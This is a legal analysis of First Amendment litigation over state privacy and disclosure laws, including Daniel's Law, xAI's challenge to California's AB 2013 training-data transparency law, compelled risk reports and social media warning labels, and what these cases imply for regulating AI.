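In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer found the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, online. He went there to kill her, shot her son Daniel dead and critically wounded her husband. The state responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and family members living with them tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted telephone number. A company that is still disclosing the information more than ten business days later owes at least $1,000 for each violation.

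Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps people send these notices, took over the claims of about 19,000 people and sued many businesses, including people-search sites, Zillow and Thomson Reuters. A business that ignored notices from all of those people would owe at least $19 million.

The businesses argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face, but a federal trial judge, Harvey Bartle, upheld it in 2024. He agreed that the law restricted speech because of its content, but he applied a test that the Supreme Court had used in 1989 in the case of a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name, and found that New Jersey's interest in privacy met it. He also interpreted the law to punish only negligent companies, because he thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional.

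On appeal, the New Jersey Attorney General's *Atlas Data Privacy v We Inform* (2025) argues that privacy laws have long coexisted with the First Amendment and that most of the affected speech is commercial. Judge Stephanos Bibas found the case difficult in the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025). The businesses conceded that the state's interests were compelling, so the dispute was over how carefully the state had drafted the law. Bibas worried that a company facing automatic liability and a ten-day deadline would remove more information than the law required. His court therefore asked New Jersey's Supreme Court whether the law requires fault.

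On August 12, 2026, that court unanimously answered no for actual damages. Pierre-Louis (2026), in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, noted that the legislature had deleted a negligence standard in 2022 but kept a fault requirement for punitive damages. She declined to restore the deleted standard and left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit. Her answer removed the feature that Bartle had relied on to uphold the law. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought her ruling had probably doomed the law.

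The Third Circuit had not decided the constitutional question by early December. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that in September the court declined to halt the exchange of evidence in the trial court during the appeal. The businesses therefore have to keep paying for litigation under a law that the court may soon strike down.

Narrower challenges have failed. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against a journalist who wanted to publish the street address of a police director who lived about two hours from the city he served. *Free Speech and Doxing*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses the decision as the major recent case on publishing officials' addresses. In April 2026, a federal court also upheld Daniel's Law as applied to a Democratic fundraising company, even though it affected political speech,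 according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

Brokers later won a much larger victory on October 27, 2026, when the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version of the law. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges found it content-based and its liability too broad. An official in West Virginia could sue without first asking the company to remove anything. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny rather than Bartle's gentler privacy test (The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses and Phone Numbers of Certain Officials*, 2025). New Jersey can still point to its law's notice and ten-day period, but no longer to a fault requirement.

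This litigation suggests that strict state data rules for AI may be open to constitutional challenge. If a state fined a developer whenever a model's training data contained a protected home address, a developer that copies billions of web pages might delete large amounts of lawful material to be safe, because it cannot recognise every such address. A rule that required developers to remove particular records after receiving notice, and penalised only careless or deliberate failures, would be much easier to defend.

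### The dispute over a new Lochner

Breyer also warned in *Sorrell* that the majority might be reviving *Lochner v. New York* (1905), where the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakery workers to 60 hours a week because it interfered with freedom of contract. Judges used similar reasoning against economic regulation until the Court abandoned it in 1937. Critics think companies are now getting similar protection through the First Amendment.

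Amanda Shanor makes that case in *The New Lochner* (2016). Almost everything a business does involves communication, including its contracts, labels, accounts and customer records. She argues that if judges closely examine every rule that burdens communication, they could strike down almost any regulation. She also points out that companies now use a protection created for buyers' benefit to avoid giving buyers information.

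Jeremy Kessler and David Pozen look further back in *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (2018). They describe how civil libertarians and courts in the mid-twentieth century settled on a formally neutral free speech law that paid little attention to economic power. Under such a law, a large company resisting regulation can claim the same right as a dissenter resisting censorship. They think the problem lies in the doctrine itself, so replacing a few judges would not solve it.

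Jane Bambauer answers the claim that data is just another commodity in *Is Data Speech?* (2014). She proposes that when it is unclear whether the First Amendment applies, courts should look at why the government is regulating. Lawmakers restrict databases because they worry that people will learn from the data and act on it, not because of the electricity databases use or the noise they make. She argues that free speech includes a right to create knowledge, so a rule meant to stop people learning should face constitutional scrutiny. Eugene Volokh had made a related argument in 2000, that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from talking about you. Defenders of this view can also say that *Lochner* relied on a freedom the Constitution never mentions, while the First Amendment expressly protects speech.

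The textual reply is weaker than it looks, since the word "speech" does not tell a judge whether a credit file is speech. Bambauer's argument about motive is harder to dismiss. It is a particular problem for AI regulators because training a model extracts knowledge from data, and some safety rules would deliberately keep certain knowledge out of models. But her test would also cover laws against insider trading and the misuse of credit files, which exist because of what people do with information, and few judges want to examine all such laws from scratch.

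So far the courts have not gone as far as Breyer feared. Federal limits on credit files and medical records remain in force, and Illinois still requires consent for faceprints. The Fourth Circuit's decision does not clearly support the critics either, because West Virginia had restricted the publication of true facts about public officials, which newspapers also care about. Shanor's concern that judges have no clear stopping point is better supported, because Bartle and the West Virginia trial judge chose different tests for similar laws passed for the same reason.

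### Which AI data rules resemble Vermont's

The exposure ratings below are estimates, because no appeals court has applied *Sorrell* to a limit on AI training.

| Hypothetical rule | Closest precedent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a model on identifiable medical records without consent, apart from a few narrow exceptions | The health-privacy rule that Kennedy contrasted with Vermont's law | Low |
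| Nobody may extract faceprints from online photographs without consent | The Clearview rulings | Fairly low, though no appeals court has confirmed them |
| Developers may sell users' chat logs to anyone except advertisers | *Sorrell* | High |
| Developers may not train on political writing, because chatbots might become too persuasive | *Sorrell* | Very high |
| Only approved laboratories may train models on data about dangerous pathogens | None close | Uncertain |
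| Developers must hand customers' data to other businesses on request | New York City's delivery-app law | High |

New York City required services such as DoorDash to give restaurants their customers' details, including email and home addresses. The Second Circuit declared the law unconstitutional on August 5, 2026, after the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) had filed a brief against the city. The law made one private business help another, so a duty to give an AI safety agency the data it needs to investigate an accident would be easier to defend.

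Pathogen data is the hardest case in the table. A rule against training on it would apply because of what the data contains, and its purpose would be to stop a model from learning that content. Under Bambauer's approach, that alone calls for close scrutiny. The state has a far more serious interest than Vermont had, and it is not trying to help one side of a debate. But if anyone could still download and read the same data, a developer would ask why the state had forbidden only training. The state would need evidence that a model trained on the data gives users dangerous abilities they could not get by reading it themselves.

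Exemptions make a rule more vulnerable to challenge in two ways. They undercut the state's stated reason for the rule, as they did Vermont's privacy argument, and they can show whom the state favours. A ban on training with public posts would look suspicious if it exempted universities and the state's own chatbot, unless they posed less risk. The exemptions in California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose facts about their training data, also raise the question of whether what they exempt poses less risk.

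A state does not have to regulate everyone, however. In *Trans Union*, the court allowed Congress to single out credit bureaus because of the unusual data they held. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that named a single company, partly because the company collected so much data and was exposed to control by China. A state can cite those cases to defend a limit that applies only to models above a certain size, if larger models are more dangerous. It could justify an exemption for approved pathogen laboratories by pointing to their security, but the exemption would be much harder to defend if officials approved laboratories according to what they planned to publish.

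Legislators should also be careful about how they explain a data rule, because a state cannot easily take back a legislative finding that some companies are too persuasive. An ambiguous definition is easier to fix, since the state can clarify it later. New Jersey's 2026 data-broker law includes a ban on selling sensitive data, and regulators have said they will consider complaints that it is unclear when they enforce it, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

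## Public disclosure of facts about training data: xAI v. Bonta

A state can address concerns about training data by requiring disclosure instead of restricting the data's use. California's AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used and lets them train on anything other laws allow. xAI sued to block it on December 29, 2025, three days before it took effect, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

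### What AB 2013 requires

The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to the public in California, free or for money. Before each release or substantial update, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. The duty also covers systems released since January 1, 2022. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out, the text has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

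1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
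9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why.
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose.

Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The summary must address the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, and the statute does not say how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. The statute sets no penalty. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

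The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity. xAI cited these exemptions in its complaint as evidence that the law is content-based. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, and he is mostly right. California says it wants to inform customers, and the public cannot buy a military system. The security exemption fits that purpose less well, because a bank choosing a security tool may want to know what data went into it.

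OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. xAI posted its summary on December 30, 2025, the day after it filed the lawsuit. According to Popular AI, xAI's summary names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's is similarly general, though it adds that the company began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could not learn from either document whether a model had trained on a particular drawing.

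### The order of March 4, 2026

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes its motion as calling AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement" that fails strict scrutiny. Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, denied the motion on March 4.

Bernal first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but under Ninth Circuit precedent a required disclosure can still be commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. He reasoned that AB 2013 does this by helping people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data.

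xAI objected that California really wanted to influence Grok's opinions by exposing the data behind them. It quoted a phrase about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates what a model produces. Some customers may use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, but he thought they were entitled to.

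The legislative record helps xAI more than this answer suggests. A California Senate committee also wrote that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases", and in *Sorrell* the Supreme Court used similar material against Vermont. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, argues that "bias" here means a technical flaw, such as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes is wrong about weekends. The statute's list of twelve topics doesn't mention bias, which supports that reading.

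Bernal then applied the Central Hudson test instead of Zauderer review, because the Supreme Court has made little use of Zauderer review outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 does not regulate advertising. He did so even though he wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as Zauderer review requires.

That choice is debatable, because the Ninth Circuit did not limit Zauderer review to preventing deception in its cases on soda and cell-phone warnings. But those warning requirements applied to advertisements and to notices in shops. AB 2013 is more like Oregon's law on drug-price reports, which was reviewed under the Central Hudson test, because both laws apply whether or not a company advertises.

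Applying the Central Hudson test, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought evidence might later show that the summaries do little to help with important decisions, or that the law goes further than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, so he denied it an injunction.

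The order is most vulnerable on the burden of proof. The Central Hudson test requires the state to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever bears the burden at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. Gaps in the evidence should therefore have hurt California, but Bernal counted them against xAI. One defense is that xAI brought an as-applied challenge, so it at least had to show how the law would affect xAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

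### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

On appeal, xAI mainly argues that the summaries are not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applies. It relies on *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which the Supreme Court described commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that the Court wrote "usually defined" and that xAI left out "usually." The omission is embarrassing, but the word does not establish what other speech counts as commercial.

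xAI also argues that the Central Hudson test was never meant for a company that would rather say nothing. In its Supreme Court brief in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, xAI reasons that if a company is not advertising, the state has no commercial speech to regulate and is "just compelling speech". The brief also calls the Ninth Circuit's approach circular. Customers might use the information, so the disclosure is commercial. The same fact gives the state its substantial interest, and publishing the information then automatically advances that interest. Brett Kavanaugh, when he was an appeals court judge, made a similar objection in the 2014 meat-labelling case, although he voted to uphold the label.

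This is xAI's best argument, because a test that the state always passes hardly limits what the state can do. The law must still be no more extensive than necessary, but that requirement has little effect if the state's only goal is to inform people.

xAI's other arguments are less persuasive:

- **The Oregon case involved reports to an agency.** AB 2013 makes the company itself address the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that Oregon publishes most of what it receives. That reply is incomplete, because Judge Koh relied partly on the companies' freedom to give their own account. But xAI writes its own summary and may add whatever it likes, so it has that freedom too.
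- **xAI has no economic reason to publish the summaries.** Neither does a food company that has to disclose saturated fat. If this argument worked, it would endanger a great many product labels.
- **Two topics require explanations.** A developer must say how its datasets further the system's purpose and why it cleaned them. Nobody will argue about a developer that removed duplicates. A developer that removed text it considered hateful would have to explain a more contested choice, which brings the duty closer to the law on social media moderation that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

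xAI has also been inconsistent. It denies that the summaries resemble ingredient labels, but at the February hearing it compared training data to ingredients to support its claim that the law takes its trade secrets.

### The defense of the law

California argues that the summaries are factual product disclosures and deserve a lenient test. It says they help people compare systems and understand where a system's biases and limitations might come from. The state claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

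The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, and says that transparency lets users make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The point about citizens is attractive but risky for California, because a disclosure looks less like commercial speech the more it serves public debate about AI.

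Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology focuses on customers' practical needs. A financial adviser may need to know whether a model was trained on confidential market information, and a hospital has to protect patients' privacy. Parents may worry that a chatbot was trained on images of child abuse, which researchers have found in several prominent datasets.

Summaries as general as those from OpenAI and xAI would not answer most of these questions. None of the twelve topics mentions abuse images, and an adviser can learn nothing about confidential market information from the phrase "public internet data". Such general summaries place little burden on developers, which is a good argument for the law under Zauderer review. Under the Central Hudson test, however, California must also show that somebody learns something useful from them. The nonprofit faces the same tension in its brief.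 It argues that developers already publish this kind of information in "model cards", the technical descriptions that accompany new models, but it also cites a Stanford index that places training data in the industry's least transparent area.

xAI has a similar problem in reverse. Its complaint calls the burden "onerous and economically devastating", yet the company has posted a summary and continues to operate. If that summary satisfies the law, the law costs xAI very little. xAI's reply brief contends that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. That might be true of a detailed list, but it is hard to believe of the groups xAI has already named.

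### The Pasadena argument and the emissions ruling

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal in Pasadena on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision as of November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and the case before Bernal is on hold until the appeal ends.

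The Ninth Circuit had partly answered Forrest's question nine days earlier, in its decision on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the reasoning. The court treated a company's report of its own emissions as commercial speech, and the duty to report them passed intermediate scrutiny because it gives investors accurate information and helps reduce emissions. Reports on the emissions of suppliers and customers were not commercial speech, because they described other people's conduct. The duty to make those reports failed strict scrutiny, partly because companies would have to rely on other firms' data or rough estimates, and partly because the state could publish estimates itself.

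The decision weakens xAI's claim that the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech has no limit. It also helps California directly, because most of the twelve topics, like a company's own emissions, are facts a company knows about its own activities. For example, xAI knows when it collected a dataset, roughly how large the dataset is and whether it paid for it.

Ownership and copyright are more like suppliers' emissions, because a developer that copies billions of web pages cannot know who owns each one. But AB 2013 lets developers name "sources or owners", so they can name the website instead. They also only have to say whether any of the data is legally protected, and almost every large developer can truthfully answer yes.

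### What each possible ruling would mean

| The Ninth Circuit's choice | AB 2013 | Other disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Probably unenforceable against xAI | Most duties to publish would be highly exposed unless they correct misleading advertising |
| Central Hudson test | Probably stays in force, with a trial over how useful the summaries are | Factual rules survive if the state has evidence that people can use the information |
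| Zauderer review | Very likely survives | Factual rules are fairly safe, but rules that demand opinions or predictions gain little |
| A narrow ruling on the injunction | Stays in force, or returns to Bernal for a fresh look at the evidence | Little changes, and judges keep choosing different tests |

The first outcome would matter most. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if AB 2013 fails strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's theory would call into question parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as financial, environmental and health disclosure rules. Which laws were exposed would depend on the court's reasoning. If the judges relied on the difference between publishing information and reporting it to an agency, developers could challenge SB 53's requirements to publish safety frameworks and transparency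 reports, but requirements to report incidents confidentially would be much safer.

This panel is unlikely to go that far, because three-judge panels normally have to follow the court's earlier published decisions. It seems most likely to apply the Central Hudson test, since the Ninth Circuit used that test for Oregon's price reports and the same level of review for disclosures of companies' own emissions. Zauderer review would be the best result for California. The nonprofit says in its brief that xAI has stopped arguing that the summaries are controversial or not factual, which would leave the company with little to argue except burden.

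A narrow ruling is also quite possible, and people would probably read too much into it. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* makes the same point about Bernal's order, which did not hold that AB 2013 is constitutional. An appeals court could affirm the order simply because xAI offered too little evidence about its own datasets, or reverse it on the burden of proof without deciding that the law is invalid.

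Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides, the Supreme Court may soon change the rules in *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan writes that the justices ask for the government's view on only about a dozen petitions each term and eventually hear roughly 70 to 75 percent of them. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* says the main question is whether intermediate review applies to a reporting duty, and whether the duty passes if it merely corrects product-specific "information asymmetries." Bernal's order relies on much the same reasoning, so a ruling for the drug makers could undo a victory for California.

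### How to write a safer factual disclosure rule

Under current law, a rule that requires a developer to publish plain facts about its own product faces fairly low constitutional risk in the Ninth Circuit. AB 2013 is somewhat more exposed because its list is open-ended and two of its topics require explanations. A legislature can reduce the risk further through drafting.

The safest rules require only facts the developer already has, such as the date it collected a dataset. A rule requiring a statement about how the dataset might affect society is less safe, because the developer would have to make a prediction.

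Each fact should also concern a product that people can use. AB 2013 meets this condition because it covers systems available to the public. If California made developers describe every dataset they own, including those used only for unreleased research models, the state would have trouble connecting the information to any transaction. The basic facts in SB 53's transparency reports, such as a model's release date and supported languages, are even safer from challenge because customers expect to find them on a product page.

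Ranges reduce the burden and make it harder to argue that a rule demands more than necessary, but they have to be narrow enough to be useful to readers. Before passing the law, a legislature could ask hospitals, banks and other buyers which facts they would use, and put their answers in the record. The answers would give the state evidence for a Central Hudson trial and show where a range is enough.

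A rule should also avoid making developers describe contested matters in the state's terms. If a state wants to know whether a model has learned mostly from American sources, requiring developers to say whether their data is "culturally biased" would force them to apply the state's label to themselves. The state could instead require the approximate share of text in each language and from each country, where the developer knows it, and let readers judge. AB 2013 mostly takes the second approach, and developers write the summaries in their own words. California could have made Forrest's question easier to answer by deleting "not limited to" and ending the list after twelve items.

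## Risk assessments, safety plans and mandated warnings

AB 2013 mostly makes developers report what they have already done. Other safety rules require a company to say how dangerous its product is, explain how it will limit that danger, or show customers a warning written by the government. These duties are more exposed than a duty to state a fact. Zauderer review covers only factual and uncontroversial information, and an estimate of danger is partly opinion. A company's opinion about harm to society is also hard to describe as commercial speech, so a court may apply strict scrutiny instead of the Central Hudson test. If the state writes the message, the company can also argue that the state could deliver it itself.

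Judges of different political leanings agree on much of this. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the conservative Fifth Circuit blocked a Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools. Texas compared the ratings to nutrition labels. The court disagreed because booksellers had to weigh several factors and community standards to rate a book, which made the rating a judgment rather than a fact.

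### Reports on hate speech and on risks to children

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to send the attorney general two reports a year on content moderation. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on each and count the posts it had acted against. The attorney general would publish the reports.

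X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied Zauderer review and refused an injunction, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech, because they went beyond describing a service and conveyed the company's views on contested political questions. A company that had never used "radicalization" as a category would have to take a position on it. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the law failed because California could have made moderation more transparent without imposing its own categories. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions the court had found unconstitutional.

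*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), decided a few weeks earlier, concerned a duty closer to AI safety planning. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies such as Meta, Snap and X, challenged a California law on online services that children are likely to use. Before launching such a service, a company had to write a report identifying any risk of "material detriment to children" from its handling of data. The report had to address eight factors, including whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content. The company also had to make a timed plan to reduce each risk, and give the attorney general the report on request.

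The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It reasoned that a company could not complete a report without giving an opinion on what content harms children, and that the duty to reduce the risk turned companies into censors for the state. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read what a company has to write.

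AI regulators can use the passage in the opinion where the court said that requiring companies to measure and disclose certain other kinds of risk might not create a problem. It objected to this requirement because the risk in question was that children would encounter speech the state disliked.

### When a true warning is still too controversial

The Ninth Circuit has been less consistent about health warnings. In 2015 Berkeley required shops to tell customers that if they carried a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra, they "may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF [radio-frequency] radiation". The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, objected that the guidelines include a large safety margin, so a person could exceed them without danger.

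In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court upheld the notice under Zauderer review by two votes to one. The majority found each sentence true and noted that federal regulators already required manufacturers to give users similar information. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought customers would read the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, a claim nobody had shown to be true. But in 2020 the trial judge held that federal law overrode the ordinance, after the Federal Communications Commission told him that the notice misled people.

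Friedland's concern about the overall impression has since influenced cases about cancer warnings. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". The state listed acrylamide in 1990. It forms in starchy foods such as potato chips and toast during frying, baking or roasting, and in coffee during roasting. Acrylamide causes cancer in laboratory animals, but scientists disagree about whether the amounts in food cause it in humans. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the warning for food. The statute lets the state list a chemical on the basis of animal studies, but a shopper who reads that the chemical is "known" to cause cancer will assume that it does so in people.

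California tried to fix that problem in its warning for glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The revised text included both the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classification of glyphosate as probably carcinogenic and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's finding that it was not likely to be. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit still rejected the warning, again by two votes to one. The majority thought that the warning as a whole conveyed the message that glyphosate was dangerous, which most regulators disputed. The warning did not qualify for Zauderer review and failed the Central Hudson test, partly because the state could publicise its view without using the sellers' labels.

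Under the glyphosate decision, a state cannot make a disputed warning constitutional simply by attributing the claim to someone else and mentioning the disagreement. Berkeley's notice also cited an outside authority, but nobody disputed what the federal guidelines were. For AI, this suggests that a rule requiring a developer to publish a measured test score is more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring it to tell users that some experts think AI could kill them.

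### Conflict minerals and climate risk

A company may also have to describe its own business in words that imply guilt. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to say, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free".

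The D.C. Circuit struck down that phrase in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* in 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that it made a company "confess blood on its hands", which he considered a moral judgment about the company's role in a distant war. Judge Sri Srinivasan answered in dissent that Congress had defined the phrase and that companies could explain it to readers. The court left in place the duties to investigate suppliers and to file a report. A court can therefore strike down a required label but uphold the duty to report the underlying facts, as long as that duty does not depend on the label.

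The newest ruling concerns California's climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and their measures to reduce them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. A trial judge refused to block either law, but in November 2025, about six weeks before the first SB 261 reports were due, the Ninth Circuit suspended that law during the appeal. On November 9, 2026, the court allowed the requirement that companies report their own emissions to go ahead but kept SB 261 blocked.

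The result on SB 261 is probably the worst precedent for AI safety laws. Investors have an obvious interest in whether floods could close a company's factories, and each company would have described its business in its own words. But the reports would have consisted largely of predictions about risks and plans for dealing with them, as AI safety frameworks do.

### Mental-health labels on social media

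Four states have passed laws requiring mental-health warnings on social media, and NetChoice has sued over all of them.

| State | Who sees the warning, and when | What it must convey | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Minors, after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., then every 30 minutes; a platform may design its own system instead | Research-based information about effects on the developing brain and on health | Injunction since November 2025; appeal in the Tenth Circuit |
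| Minnesota | Every user, on every visit | A link between "too much social media use" and several harms | On hold since July 2026 |
| California | Users the platform has not reasonably found to be adults, on first use each day, after three hours, then hourly | A warning attributed to the Surgeon General | Due to start January 1, 2027; under challenge |
| New York | Users of the platforms it covers | Threats to mental and physical health | Under challenge since November 13, 2026 |

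Colorado's law was the first to get a ruling. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025) blocked it on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before it was to take effect. The law let a platform write its own message, as long as peer-reviewed articles or a state collection of research supported it. The state argued that this flexibility helped its case, but Martínez thought it irrelevant because the companies still had to speak when they would rather not.

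He refused to apply either of the more lenient tests. According to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State Sponsored Speech*, he reasoned that the messages were not advertisements, proposed no transaction and gave platforms no economic benefit, and that they expressed opinions people still debate. He accepted that protecting children's health was a compelling interest. But he found that Colorado had probably not chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it, so the law failed strict scrutiny.

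Both Republican and Democratic officials support Colorado in its appeal. Utah filed a brief for itself, 42 other states and the District of Columbia. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) calls the messages "fact-based notices" about products that many users find addictive. MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) reports NetChoice's reply, which compares the law to requiring warnings before films or on book jackets. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also urged the court to keep the injunction.

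Minnesota's label is more intrusive because adults see it too, and nobody can turn it off. According to NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the state health department first published four pages of possible warnings in February 2026. After NetChoice sued, the department replaced them with a single message. It opens with "THE STATE OF MINNESOTA REQUIRES THIS MESSAGE", followed by a statement that "some studies have shown" a link between heavy use and anxiety, depression, poor sleep, and problems with eating and body image, and ends with contact details for a crisis hotline.

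These changes make the label easier to defend, because users can see whose message it is and the claim is modest. NetChoice objects that the label does not identify the studies, say how much use is too much or mention contrary research. Platforms also may not add anything to the label that makes it less prominent. In a later filing, NetChoice (2026) accuses the state of making companies "parrot the State's talking points". Attorney General Keith Ellison answers that there is "little risk that the Act will chill speech", as quoted in MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). He has a point about the platforms' users, who can read and post whatever they like after one click, but a compelled-speech claim does not depend on whether the law chills anyone else's speech. The law was already on hold on the day it was due to take effect, according to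 Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025) sets the wording of a warning label for social media. The label cites the Surgeon General's warning that social media is linked to serious harm to mental health and "has not been proven safe for young users". It also includes an acknowledgement that social media may benefit some of them. On first use each day, the label must fill a quarter of the screen for ten seconds unless the user closes it. After three hours of use, it must fill three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot skip it.

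NetChoice alleges that the label is an attempt to make companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (quoted in Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and that California is using public health as a back door to regulating speech (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). The state can reply that the Surgeon General did issue such a warning, but California tried a similar attribution in the glyphosate case and lost. The label's size is a separate weakness, because San Francisco lost under the lenient Zauderer test when its soda warning filled a fifth of an advertisement, and that decision binds the California court.

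New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025) places it among state efforts to curb features that keep people on a platform, such as likes and push notifications. New York can therefore argue that its warnings are about a product's design, not what other users post. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the challenge on November 13. According to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice argues that the law makes companies "speak the state's preferred message" and compares it to Colorado's.

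The evidence for these labels is weaker than the evidence for cigarette warnings, to which the states often compare them. AB 56 cites a study in which children and adolescents who used social media for at least three hours a day had double the risk of poor mental health, but that finding does not show which caused the other. Judge Jerry Smith upheld the graphic cigarette warnings in March 2024, but two weeks earlier he had ruled that Texas could not make pornography websites post warnings about damage to the brain, because the claims were too controversial. A state that required chatbots to carry a mental-health warning now would have even less research to cite.

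### How the frontier AI laws compare

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not require a developer to repeat a state-written warning. No appeals court has reviewed the duties they impose, so the ratings below are estimates.

| Duty | Closest ruling | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to an agency | Oregon's drug-price reports | Low |
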